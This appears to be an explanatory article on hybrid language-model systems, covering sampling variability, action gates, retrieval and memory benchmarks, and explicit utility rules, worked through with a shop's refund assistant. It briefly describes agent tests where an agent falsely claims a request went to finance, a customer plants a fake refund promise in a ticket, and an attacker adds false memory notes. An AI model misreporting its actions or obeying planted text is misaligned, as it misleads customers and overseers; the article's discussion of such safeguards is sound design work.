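# Hybrid language-model systems: external memory, scoring, retrieval and the separation of generation from decision

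## What is a hybrid language-model system?

A hybrid language-model system combines a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, with components that are not language models, such as databases, search functions, ranking formulas, checking programs and ordinary code. In a pure language-model pipeline, by contrast, the model's output determines what the system answers or does. Both kinds of system can hold a conversation, look things up and take actions such as paying out money. Designers of hybrid systems often aim to separate generation from decision, so that the model writes text and supplies estimates while an explicit rule outside the model selects what happens.

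### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A routine called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

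Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with a customer-support agent that has four possible next steps. If $z_i$ is the score of option $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Low temperatures pile the probability onto the leading option and high ones spread it out.

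| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate to a person | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask a question | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

At a temperature of 1, then, about one run in five escalates the case and about one in fifty goes straight to a denial, although the customer wrote the same words every time. (Real systems split such steps into several tokens, which changes nothing in the argument.)

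In each call, the model can use only what it learned in training and the text in its input window. The window has a limited length and holds the instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools and any documents the software has added. The model retains nothing from one call to the next. When a chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation, the software has sent it the transcript again.

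The same request can get different answers because of sampling. Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling, since the decoder then always takes the top-scoring token, but answers still vary. Servers process many people's requests together in batches, and the make-up of a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, the sums then differ very slightly, which can change which of two almost tied tokens scores highest, and the rest of the answer continues from that different token. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates another cause, the reuse of stored computation for the opening of a text that the server has processed before. When requests were sent one at a time with that reuse switched off, the outputs repeated token for token.

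According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), numerical variation has little effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 but a considerable effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. The two leading options in the toy case, at 0.637 and 0.202, both fall in that range. Hydari and Iqbal point out that even a sampled answer is repeatable in principle if the random seed, model, input and hardware conditions are fixed. A shop that rents its model from a provider controls few of these. The input also changes when the shop's own records change, such as when an order's status is updated between calls.

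When a system reads a language model's output as a command, a different token can change what the command does, whereas in a chat it often changes only the wording.

### The parts around the model

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service assistant. A customer writes that her coffee machine, order A173, has stopped working and that she wants her $240 back. She says somebody at the shop promised her a refund last week. Under the shop's rules, customers can get a full refund within 30 days of delivery, and staff handle any later request. The machine arrived 41 days ago, so the assistant should pass the case to staff without paying or promising her anything.

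Any such assistant needs a *scaffold*, the ordinary code that calls the model, passes data between components and carries out actions. A pure pipeline needs one too, because the model only outputs text and a program has to act on it. The model is called the *generator* when it produces text, plans or candidate actions.

An *external memory* keeps information between sessions. Here it would hold the order record and notes from earlier conversations, where the assistant could check whether anyone promised a refund. Because the whole memory will not fit into the input window, a *retriever* selects the items that seem relevant and places them there. A *planner* sets the sequence of steps, so that the assistant finds the order, then judges the claim, then replies.

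When several actions are possible, such as paying, handing over or asking for a photograph, a *scoring function* gives each one a number, which the system uses to rank them. A *verifier* is a program that accepts or rejects a candidate. It might reject a refund larger than the price paid, and the generator can then make another attempt. The *action gate* is the final check that every proposed action must pass before taking effect. In this shop, it would block any payment on an order more than 30 days old, whatever the earlier steps had produced.

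Few systems have the full set. Developers often fill one of these roles with a second language-model call, such as one that grades the first call's answer. This grader is separate from the generator, but it reintroduces the variability described above.

### One refund request, handled two ways

*When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes the standard workflow of τ²-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks. In this workflow, which is effectively the pure pipeline, a single model follows a written policy, talks to the customer and runs the back-end tools directly.

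For order A173, the scaffold combines the shop's rules, the list of tools and the customer's message into one input. The model generates a request to look up the order. The scaffold runs the lookup, appends the record with its delivery date, and calls the model again. The next few tokens determine whether the scaffold correctly hands the case to staff or wrongly pays a $240 refund. The 30-day rule is in the input either way and makes the right output more likely, but no code checks the order's 41 days against it.

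An agent can do damage through its replies as well as through how it handles money. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes support-desk tests of this kind. In one, a customer demands a refund far above the agent's limit, and a wrong answer promises it or says the request is with the finance department when nobody has sent it there. In another, the user asks the agent to confirm a goodwill credit that no connected tool can issue. In a third, which is similar to the coffee-machine case, the customer has planted a comment in the ticket saying that a staff member promised a full refund.

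A hybrid version could follow the design built at the chatbot company Rasa and described in *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024). The model translates the conversation into a short sequence of commands from a list of seven, such as starting a task, filling in a field or handing over to a human. Developers write each task in advance as a series of steps and branches, and code executes them.

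In the coffee machine example, the model would output three commands: start the refund task, set the order to A173, and set the reason to "faulty". The code would then check the commands, fetch the order, count 41 days, take the branch for late requests, open a case for staff and send a reply from a template. However the customer words her complaint, the result is the same if the model outputs the same commands. The commands have no field for her remark about last week's promise, so it cannot change which branch the code takes.

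The model is useful because it can interpret what users write. In an example from Bocklisch and colleagues, a customer answers "sadly" when asked whether they are travelling in economy class, and the model correctly sets the economy field to true. Older chatbots, which sorted each message into a fixed list of intentions, handled such replies badly.

The model can still misread the customer's message. If it outputs A137 where the customer wrote A173, the code will correctly apply the 30-day rule to another customer's order. The template also matters, because if the scaffold let the model write the final message freely, that message could promise a refund even while the payment tool stayed locked. Sending a message to a customer is also an action, and a design that controls only payments leaves messages unchecked.

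In practice, systems range between the two designs. The retail tools examined in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) have 32 built-in policy checks, compared with 18 in the airline tools, and the retail checks close gaps in the written policy. An agent that looks like a pure pipeline on those retail tasks is already working behind an action gate, so some of its good behaviour is due to the tools.

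### What "separating generation from decision" means

*Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026, IBM Research) gives the most exact statement of the separation of generation from decision. In many current systems, a single model call interprets the situation, estimates what matters, selects an action and writes the output. Sun moves the selection into a separate decision function, which receives the relevant information and returns one action from a finite list. The same information always yields the same action. The model may still summarise the conversation, estimate how likely a customer's story is to be true, or propose candidate actions. The decision function can be a hand-written rule, a learned function or an optimisation, as long as it is explicit and repeatable.

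Writing the rule into the model's instructions fails this test of separation, because the model's output still determines what happens at every turn. Vatsa and Eiers (2026) tried this in *Bellman Language Models* with a decision policy computed in advance. Putting the policy in the prompt made the model more accurate than it was alone but saved no work, whereas having code execute the policy was more accurate still and took less work. Running the model at temperature zero also fails, because the rule remains in the model's parameters and the output does not reliably repeat on a shared server.

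A system can meet the definition even if the estimates fed into its rule are noisy or the rule itself is foolish. For example, "refund everyone" is an explicit and repeatable rule.

Separation does make it possible to find the fault. In one of Sun's experiments, a system using Llama 3 8B, a small open model, had to schedule meetings from incomplete requests. When one detail was missing, it failed in a quarter of runs. The logs of the main failures showed that the system had correctly estimated that only the meeting's length was missing, and the rule had correctly chosen to ask the user. But the component that worded the question asked about the start time, which the user had already given. Restricting that component to the missing details raised the success rate to 100%, with no change to the estimator or the rule.

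In a second experiment, a model had to decide whether the passages retrieved so far were enough to answer a question or whether to fetch more. On questions whose answer lay a little further down the search results, the model working alone succeeded about one time in eight. In 64% of its failures on these questions, it wrote that the answer was absent from the passages but chose to stop anyway. When the same model supplied only a probability, and a fixed threshold turned that into "stop" or "continue", success rose to about seven in eight. The gains are large, but they come from 50 questions and a very small model, IBM's Granite 4 Micro, and Sun accepts that stronger models may narrow the gap.

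### Where the idea came from

The oldest ancestors of hybrid language-model systems are symbolic cognitive architectures, programs meant to reproduce the general workings of a mind with explicit rules. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) traces one of the best known, Soar, to work by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon between the late 1950s and the mid-1970s. In Soar, some rules propose and rank actions, the program selects the best one, and other rules carry it out. If the ranking produces a tie, Soar creates a sub-problem to resolve it, then stores the solution as a new rule so that it doesn't have to search again. Another architecture, ACT-R, stores knowledge of facts separately from knowledge of how to do things.

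Builders of dialogue systems arrived at a similar division. According to Vatsa and Eiers, systems of the 2000s and 2010s kept an estimate of what the user wanted and computed each move from it. They were weak at language because their components for interpreting users' language were narrow and error-prone, and their replies came mostly from templates. The cognitive architectures had a related problem, since they needed many rules written in advance and worked only in domains that logical statements could describe.

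Language models filled that gap, and *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (CoALA, 2023) described how the old parts might fit around them. CoALA treats a language model as a very large set of rewriting rules. Given a prompt $X$, the model assigns a probability $P(Y \mid X)$ to each continuation $Y$ and samples one. CoALA adds a working memory for the current task and long-term memories for past events, facts and procedures. The agent repeatedly proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it. In the paper's example, a retail assistant has one memory for the items on sale and another for each customer's purchases. The assistant may write only to the purchase memory, since it should not change the inventory or its own code.

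CoALA does not require generation and decision to be separate, though. A language model may do the evaluation, and three of the five well-known agents it compares have a proposal step but no evaluation or selection. CoALA advises using code "sparingly", because code is brittle in situations the designer did not foresee. This advice suits an open-ended assistant better than a refund desk, which already has written rules.

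CoALA also left open how to build a particular agent. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking designs from psychology and classical computer science. Its "agent template" is a graph without loops in which each node is a language model or a tool, and the arrows set the order in which the nodes run and which outputs feed which inputs. In one example, which comes close to Sun's separation, language models estimate how much the agent would lose by taking each available action and how much it would learn. A formula then turns those estimates into a probability for each action, and a random draw using those probabilities picks one. Other templates put a language model in every node, so an agent that follows a template may still leave the decision to a language model.

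Liu and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the field should look for one best design. They reply with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single strategy wins on all tasks, but they grant that one design might win on a restricted range of tasks. People give agents a fairly restricted range, so the theorem is a weaker argument against a single best design than it seems. The second objection is that language models call for entirely new designs. They reply that today's agents still face the decision problems that earlier research described, though they concede that newer reasoning models often break a problem into parts unaided, which several of the older templates were meant to do.

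It is doubtful how much of this was actually inherited from earlier systems. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compared ten historical architectures with eight general agent frameworks and 42 specialised systems. It found that modern developers had rebuilt much of the old machinery, but often without any documented borrowing.

The latest version of the idea, from October 2026, again concerns customer support. Vatsa and Eiers noticed that the situations in which an agent must make decisions recur, even though its replies keep changing. They reduced logged conversations to a short list of states and used a solver to compute the lowest-cost move for each state once. Code then made those moves, and the model handled whatever the list did not cover. On simulated telephone-support tasks, this raised the share solved by Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, from 29% to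 96%. The system still needs the model because the solver can choose only among listed moves, and new situations call for new ones. The method brought no improvement on two retail benchmarks, where the model alone already solved most of the tasks. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), which tests a specialised decision model in a similar role, likewise finds little room for improvement where the agent already chooses its tools accurately.

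## How do external memory and retrieval work, and how reliable are they?

An external memory helps only if the system can find the right item in it. A shop that has run its assistant for a year may hold thousands of notes from earlier conversations. When the coffee-machine customer mentions last week's promise, the retriever has to find the few relevant notes. Basic retrieval is arithmetic, so the same query over the same index returns the same items every time. This makes it more predictable than the generator it feeds, but it can still return the wrong notes.

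### How a retriever finds an item

The first step is *embedding*. A small neural network turns each stored text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, tested a typical system whose vectors have 1,536 numbers each. When a query arrives, the same network embeds it, and the retriever computes the *cosine similarity* between the query $q$ and each stored item $d$:

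$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With vectors of two numbers, a query at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 against a note at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.28 against a note at (0.8, −0.6).

The retriever then sorts the items by score and keeps the best $k$, a step called *top-k selection*. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit used $k = 20$. Comparing the query with every vector in a large store takes too long, so databases use an index that checks only the regions likely to contain close matches and occasionally misses one. Unless the developer adds a minimum score, top-k selection returns $k$ items even when nothing in the store is relevant.

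Cosine similarity mostly measures whether two texts are about the same thing. A note that staff promised a refund and a note that staff refused one will both score well. Embeddings are also poor at exact strings, and orders A173 and A137 may land almost on the same spot. For this reason many systems run a keyword search as well, usually with a formula called BM25:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\text{IDF}(w)\,\frac{f(w,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

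Here $f(w,d)$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs in the item, $|d|$ is the item's length, and $L$ is the average item length. $\text{IDF}(w)$ is larger for words that few items contain, so a match on "A173" adds far more to the score than a match on "refund". The setting $k_1$ controls how quickly repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and $b$ controls how heavily the formula marks down long items.

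The two searches produce scores on different scales, so adding them makes little sense. *Reciprocal rank fusion* uses only each item's position in each list:

$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_{\text{lists}}\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}(d)}$$

Suppose one note ranks first in the embedding search and tenth in the keyword search. It scores 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307. A note that ranks third in both scores 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317, so it ranks higher overall. The constant 60, added to each rank, shrinks the advantage of ranking first. Without it, the first note would score 1.1 and the second 0.67.

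*Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Zep, a product that simultaneously runs an embedding search, a BM25 keyword search and a walk through a graph of linked facts. It merges the three lists by reciprocal rank fusion, and further models then re-rank the merged list. When Zhou and colleagues gave keywords more weight in another system, the share of needed evidence it found fell from 49.9% to 44.3%.

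The wording of the query matters too, because users' questions often make poor search terms. In the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" and needs a log from two sessions ago that shares almost no words with the question. Some systems therefore have a language model plan the search first. In one case that Zhou and colleagues tested, planning raised the share of evidence found from 86.4% to 90.6%, but adding a round of reflection afterwards lowered it to 88.6%.

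Retrieval can also take account of things other than content. In *Generative Agents*, a 2023 study by Park and colleagues, 25 simulated characters lived in a small town, and each kept a growing list of timestamped observations. An explicit rule selected which ones a character's model would see:

$$\text{score}=\text{recency}+\text{importance}+\text{relevance}$$

Recency decays exponentially with the time since the system last used the memory. Relevance is the cosine similarity to the current situation. Importance is a whole number that the language model assigned when it stored the observation, low for making breakfast and high for a break-up. The program rescales all three to between 0 and 1 before adding them. If last week's refund promise scores 0.4 for recency, 0.8 for importance and 0.9 for relevance, its total is 2.1, so it ranks above a chat from this morning about delivery times that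 scores 1.0, 0.1 and 0.5, for a total of 1.6. A model supplies one of the estimates and fixed arithmetic makes the selection, which is the pattern Sun recommends for decisions in general.

### How a memory changes over time

Unlike a document library, which can stay fixed, an agent's memory has to change as the agent works. Du describes a cycle of writing, managing and reading, in which what the agent reads shapes its actions and its actions determine what it writes next. A bad entry can therefore affect many later steps. If an agent records that a certain tool always fails, it will stop using the tool and never collect the evidence that would correct the record.

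To write to external memory, a system usually starts by using a language model to extract facts. In the system that Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit tested, code splits the conversation into batches of ten messages. A small model reduces each batch to short standalone facts, such as "user is vegetarian", and the system embeds and stores them. A carefully designed system also drops greetings and small talk, standardizes dates and names, and tags each fact with its time and source.

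Managing the store includes *consolidation*, which combines several records into one. In Du's example, a user corrects an assistant's date format on three separate days, and consolidation merges the three events into a single preference for day, month, year. This saves space, but repeated summarising loses rare details. Du imagines a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly, which is still present after one round of summarising but missing by the third.

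New facts may also contradict old ones, and designers disagree about how to handle this. In Mem0, a widely used open-source memory framework, a language model issues commands to add, update or delete entries. Zep keeps the old fact but marks it as no longer valid, so the system can still answer a question about where a customer used to live. Other systems delete entries to save room, such as MemoryOS, which gives each segment a "heat" score that rises with use and decays with time, then removes the coldest segments. Marking a fact as invalid is safer than deleting it if the update turns out to be mistaken, but it does not fulfill a customer's request that the shop erase her data.

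Although the retriever may use only simple arithmetic, in many of these systems a language model determines what is stored in the memory. The variability that a hybrid design is meant to keep out of decisions can therefore return through the memory.

### Memory compared with the full history

Some models now accept a million tokens or more, so the scaffold can often paste in the entire history instead of retrieving from memory. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit compared the two approaches on three tests. LongMemEval has 500 questions, each about a history of roughly 100,000 tokens. LoCoMo has nearly 2,000 questions about ten long dialogues. PersonaMem v2 measures whether answers stay consistent with a user's personal details. In the memory version, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano extracted facts into Mem0, and the larger GPT-5-mini answered from the 20 best matches. In the other version, GPT-5-mini received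 the full history.

The full history scored higher on all three benchmarks: 82.4% against 49.0% on LongMemEval, 92.9% against 57.7% on LoCoMo, and 69.8% against 62.5% on PersonaMem v2. Extraction had shrunk each LongMemEval history about 35-fold and dropped many of the answers. The gap was smallest on PersonaMem v2 because it tests habits and preferences, the kind of stable facts that extraction keeps.

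The argument for memory is mostly about cost. Over $N$ questions, the two approaches cost

$$C_{\text{full}}=C_{\text{first}}+(N-1)\,C_{\text{cached}}\qquad C_{\text{memory}}=C_{\text{write}}+N\,C_{\text{read}}$$

The provider charges full price the first time it processes a history and 90% less when the same text is sent again. With a 100,000-token history, sending the full text costs about 2.7 cents for the first question and about 0.36 cents for each later one. Building the memory costs about 4.4 cents, and each question after that costs 0.13 cents. Memory becomes cheaper at about the tenth question, and after 20 questions it has cost 7.0 cents, compared with 9.5 cents for the full history. For a 30,000-token history, memory becomes cheaper at 13 questions, and for a 500,000-token history, at nine.

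A saving of 2.5 cents per user is small next to the loss of a third of the answers. Measured by cost per correct answer, the crossover on LongMemEval moves from about 10 questions to somewhere past 35. The calculation assumes that the history stays fixed and that the provider still has the text in its cache. A customer who returns after a week would probably pay the full price again, which favours memory. However, the memory system must also extract information from every new conversation, which favours using the full history.

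The result applies to one plain design, a flat list of facts extracted by a very cheap model. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes StateMem, a memory that records which facts have replaced which others. On LongMemEval, StateMem scored 65.6% against 66.6% for the full history when DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive open model, answered the questions. With the smaller Qwen-3.5-9B, StateMem scored 58.0% against 55.0%. StateMem's developers ran these tests themselves, with one run per setting, but even Mem0 came close to the full history with DeepSeek-V4-Flash (59.4%) and beat it with Qwen-3.5-9B (56.6%).

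*AMEMGYM* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on chats with simulated users whose circumstances change over many sessions. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is the same model's result when it is given the user's true current details. With GPT-4.1-mini answering, an external memory built on Mem0's code scored 0.291, compared with 0.203 when the model was given the full chat history. A summary that the model kept rewriting in its context window scored lowest, at 0.172.

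| Test | Answering model | Full history | Memory | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | GPT-5-mini | 82.4% | 49.0% | Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit |
| LoCoMo | GPT-5-mini | 92.9% | 57.7% | Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit |
| PersonaMem v2 | GPT-5-mini | 69.8% | 62.5% | Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit |
| LongMemEval | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.6% | 65.6% | Fan and colleagues |
| LongMemEval | Qwen-3.5-9B | 55.0% | 58.0% | Fan and colleagues |
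| LoCoMo | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.7% | 59.2% | Fan and colleagues |
| LoCoMo | Qwen-3.5-9B | 61.2% | 56.6% | Fan and colleagues |
| AMemGym | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.203 | 0.291 | Cheng and colleagues |

The studies used different models to grade answers, so comparisons across rows are rough, but much of the disagreement seems to come from how well the answering model handles long input. GPT-5-mini handles it well, and its score drops a lot when it gets only extracts. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit also gave the full LongMemEval histories to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, and it scored 48.2%, no better than GPT-5-mini working from memory. In AMemGym, Claude Sonnet 4 with the full history scored 0.336, higher than every memory system that Cheng and colleagues built around GPT-4.1-mini. A better model can therefore raise scores more than a better memory system, at least while the history fits in the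 model's context window.

Zhou and colleagues tested 12 memory systems on five kinds of work and found that the best system differed from one kind to another. Keeping the full history worked well on a database task where the order of past operations mattered, and graph-based memories worked well for joining facts from separate conversations. The graph-based memories were slow, however. Including the time to build the memory, Zep, a graph-based system, took 155 seconds per question, while a lighter system called LightMem took under 4 seconds but gave considerably worse answers.

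### When the history is too long to reread

Some histories are too long for any context window. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of web agents operating shopping sites, a forum and an office-software platform. It has 451 questions that only someone with experience of those particular sites could answer. The test comes in two versions, with about 25 million and 115 million tokens of history. Each memory system returned up to 200,000 tokens of evidence, and Qwen3.5-9B wrote the answer from that evidence.

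| Method | Correct, 25M tokens | Correct, 115M tokens | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0 |
| Embedding search over raw records | 42.8% | 38.1% | 0.1 |
| The same, with written notes added | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.2–0.3 |
| Separate stores for records, events and notes | 58.6% | 57.0% | 26–27 |
| Coding agent searching files | 69.9% | 68.7% | 177–186 |
| Coding agent with instructions, index and search tools | 74.9% | 70.1% | 108–140 |

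At this scale, using the full history is no longer an option, and having any memory at all helps enormously. The best retriever was a coding agent, a language model that opens and searches files as a programmer would. It found much more than the embedding search did, but it took around two minutes and, unlike plain retrieval, was not repeatable. A designer who wants a predictable system can have such an agent gather evidence and let code make the final choice, though the evidence may vary from run to run.

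### Where the errors come from

An error at any stage of a memory system can lead to a wrong answer. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests four systems on tasks designed to make one stage fail at a time.

Stored memories can lose important details. For example, a user might write that she is "deathly allergic to peanuts" while the memory stores only "allergic to peanuts". In one recorded failure, a character builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored facts mentioned the figures and his motivation chart but not the threshold. When the question gave his motivation as 5, the model answered that he might tinker a little, although the correct answer was no. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit found a similar case, in which a user asked how many days had passed between two museum visits. The memory held only an interest in "art-themed day trips",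 and the system answered zero instead of seven.

A memory system can store the user's original messages instead of summaries. When Zhou and colleagues made this change in LightMem, exact matches on LoCoMo rose from 8.5% to 24.2%. But Garg and colleagues found that verbatim storage makes retrieval harder, because the scattered facts haven't been organized or linked. Using a stronger model inside the memory system helped little, and on some tasks it wrote wordier entries that hurt performance.

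Memory systems can miss changes to the facts they store. In one LongMemEval example, a user went to yoga twice a week and later three times, but Mem0 stored only the first figure. On questions about changed facts, Zhou and colleagues scored Zep at 44.4%, a model given the full history at 20.0% and Mem0 at 15.6%. Zep records when a fact stopped being true, which seems to help more here than having all the text.

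Fan and colleagues built 234 scenarios in which old values come up often and new ones come up once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered only 14.9% of the questions correctly when given the full history, and 36.3% with StateMem. In StateMem, a language model marks facts as replaced, and code then follows the links between facts and flags anything that depended on the old value. For example, if a shop corrects a coffee machine's delivery date, the code flags the refund deadline computed from it. Most of the improvement came from marking replaced facts. The links contributed little, and DeepSeek did slightly better without them. The 36.3% probably overstates StateMem's reliability, because the same team designed both the scenarios and the memory system.

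Similarity search can retrieve the wrong memories. It works best when the evidence is recent and resembles the question. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the score of plain embedding search on LoCoMo fell from 37.1 to 7.4 as the evidence moved further back in the conversation. Similarity search also has trouble with questions that require following a chain of facts. In a task from Garg and colleagues, a user calls her mother after her morning espresso, plans a day trip after the call, packs snacks when she plans a trip, and takes photographs when she packs snacks. A question about what the espresso leads to shares no words with the fact that holds the answer.

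Retrieving more items helps when an answer needs several facts, such as every kind of hat a user owns. Garg and colleagues found little benefit for other questions, and retrieving more can make answers worse. When they asked about a person absent from the memory, retrieving more notes brought in more about other people, and the model sometimes answered from those. In AMemGym, the score rose from 0.275 with 10 retrieved memories to 0.291 with 30, then fell to 0.251 with 50.

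A model can also answer incorrectly when it has the right evidence. Fan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash exactly the passages it needed for 306 LongMemEval questions, and it got 36 wrong. They attributed 16 of those errors to the model using an old or incomplete version of the facts, but 16 is an upper limit because language models classified the errors and human checkers found fewer such cases. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini answered 65% of questions correctly when it received the complete records containing the answer, and 86% when it received only the relevant excerpts and some notes.

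Garg and colleagues saw few errors of this kind, but their test facts were mostly single sentences. Cheng and colleagues also found that every model they tried scored above 80% when given a user's current details directly. Models use short, clean, current facts well, and a memory is most useful when it delivers them in that form. Fan and colleagues got gains of 32 to 67 percentage points on their own scenarios by making the answering model first write out how each relevant value had changed and then apply fixed rules such as "later replaces earlier". A control prompt of the same length produced about half of the gain.

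These failures are hard to notice in use. Du points out that a broken tool returns an error message, whereas a missing memory only makes the answer slightly worse. People can at least read what an external store holds, including any goals an agent has written down, but an attacker who adds a false note can mislead the agent for as long as the note stays there.

The refund desk should therefore use an exact lookup for the facts that determine a payment. The order database can return the delivery date of A173 by its number, without an embedding, summary or similarity score. Retrieval from past conversations is better suited to questions like whether anyone discussed a refund with this customer, and a member of staff can check the results.

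### Retrieval in law and medicine

Professional research tools search a curated library instead of an agent's own notes, which avoids errors in writing and consolidating notes but not the other kinds of error. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions, which was better than GPT-4 alone but much worse than the marketing suggested. Outdated facts were a problem even in a library of genuine documents, as when one tool explained abortion law using a Supreme Court standard that the Court had since overruled.

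*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial in which law students did legal tasks with a retrieval-based tool called Vincent AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of most of the work. Students using o1-preview submitted more invented material than those without AI, while those using Vincent AI submitted about as much as those without AI. Retrieval seems to have removed the extra risk of invention, although the students could also check the tool's sources before submitting their work.

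The medical evidence is less favourable. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts graded answers from GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, with and without retrieval. Only 22% of the top 16 retrieved passages were relevant to the question. Standard retrieval made the models' answers up to 6% less factual and up to 5% less complete. Filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the search query improved results on medical exam questions. Bad passages can mislead a model that would have answered correctly without them, so retrieval helps only if the retriever is good enough.

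## How does an explicit scoring function choose an action?

In many hybrid designs, code uses the system's records and retrieved notes to score each possible action, then carries out the action with the highest score. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Getting the input numbers right is harder, and it becomes harder still when a search process uses the same function to score thousands of candidates.

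### The decision rule

Sun describes each choice as a *decision point* with three parts. The set of actions, $\mathcal{A}$, might contain refunding, asking for a receipt and handing over to staff. The context, $c$, holds what the system knows at that moment, including the conversation, the order record, any estimates from the language model, and limits such as a budget. The decision function, $\delta$, maps the context to one action. A common choice is

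$$\delta(c)=\arg\max_{a\in\mathcal{F}(c)}U(a,c)$$

where $\mathcal{F}(c)$ is the set of *feasible* actions, the ones allowed in this context, and $U$ is the *utility*, the number that ranks them. Utility is often a reward minus weighted costs:

$$U(a,c)=R(a,c)-\sum_k\lambda_k\,C_k(a,c)$$

Each $C_k$ measures one kind of drawback, such as money spent, waiting time or the risk of a mistake, and $\lambda_k$ is the weight the designer gives to one unit of it.

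A designer can therefore discourage an action by adding a penalty to its score, or exclude it by leaving it out of $\mathcal{F}(c)$. A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, but no score can make an excluded action available. The shop's 30-day limit belongs in $\mathcal{F}(c)$. Order A173 was delivered 41 days ago, so the code never scores a refund for it, regardless of how deserving the customer is estimated to be.

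### A refund worked through

Suppose another customer writes that a kettle she bought at the shop's counter last week is faulty. She gives no order number, so the assistant can't look up the sale and doesn't know whether she is eligible. The shop values a correct refund at 10 points and a wrong one at minus 40. Asking for a receipt costs 1 point, for the delay and the annoyance, and settles the matter. If $p$ is the probability that she is eligible, then

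$$U(\text{refund})=10p-40(1-p)\qquad U(\text{ask})=10p-1$$

After asking, the shop pays only if she is eligible, so it keeps the expected gain of $10p$ and avoids the loss of 40.

| Chance she is eligible | Refund now | Ask for a receipt | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −15 | 4 | Ask |
| 70% | −5 | 6 | Ask |
| 90% | 5 | 8 | Ask |
| 97.5% | 8.75 | 8.75 | Tie |
| 99% | 9.5 | 8.9 | Refund |

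At 90%, refunding at once has a positive expected score, but asking is still better because it gives up one point to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing 40. Refunding at once is better only when $40(1-p)$ is less than 1, which means $p$ is above 97.5%. In general, if a wrong refund loses $w$ points and a question loses $a$, the threshold is $1-a/w$. A shop that set the loss from a wrong refund at 10 points would refund without a receipt above 90%.

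These numbers are policy choices that a manager can dispute. She might object that some honest customers give up when asked for paperwork. If one in five eligible customers gives up, the score for asking drops to $8p-1$ and the threshold falls to about 93%. In a pure pipeline, the same trade-off would be somewhere in the model's parameters, where nobody could read it or change it by editing a number.

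### When the estimate is wrong

The formula takes $p$ as given, and in a hybrid system $p$ often comes from the language model. Suppose the model estimates $p$ at 98% when only 70% of customers in such cases are eligible. At 98%, refunding scores 9.0 and asking scores 8.8, so the code refunds. At the true rate of 70%, the expected value of refunding is −5 and that of asking is 6. The decision function is working correctly, but it will make the same mistake with every similar customer.

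An estimator is *calibrated* if, among the cases to which it gives 70%, about 70% turn out to be true. The shop could check this by counting how many customers in its logs were eligible when the model reported around 98%. If 70% were, the code could replace 0.98 with 0.70 before applying the formula, which would then give the right action.

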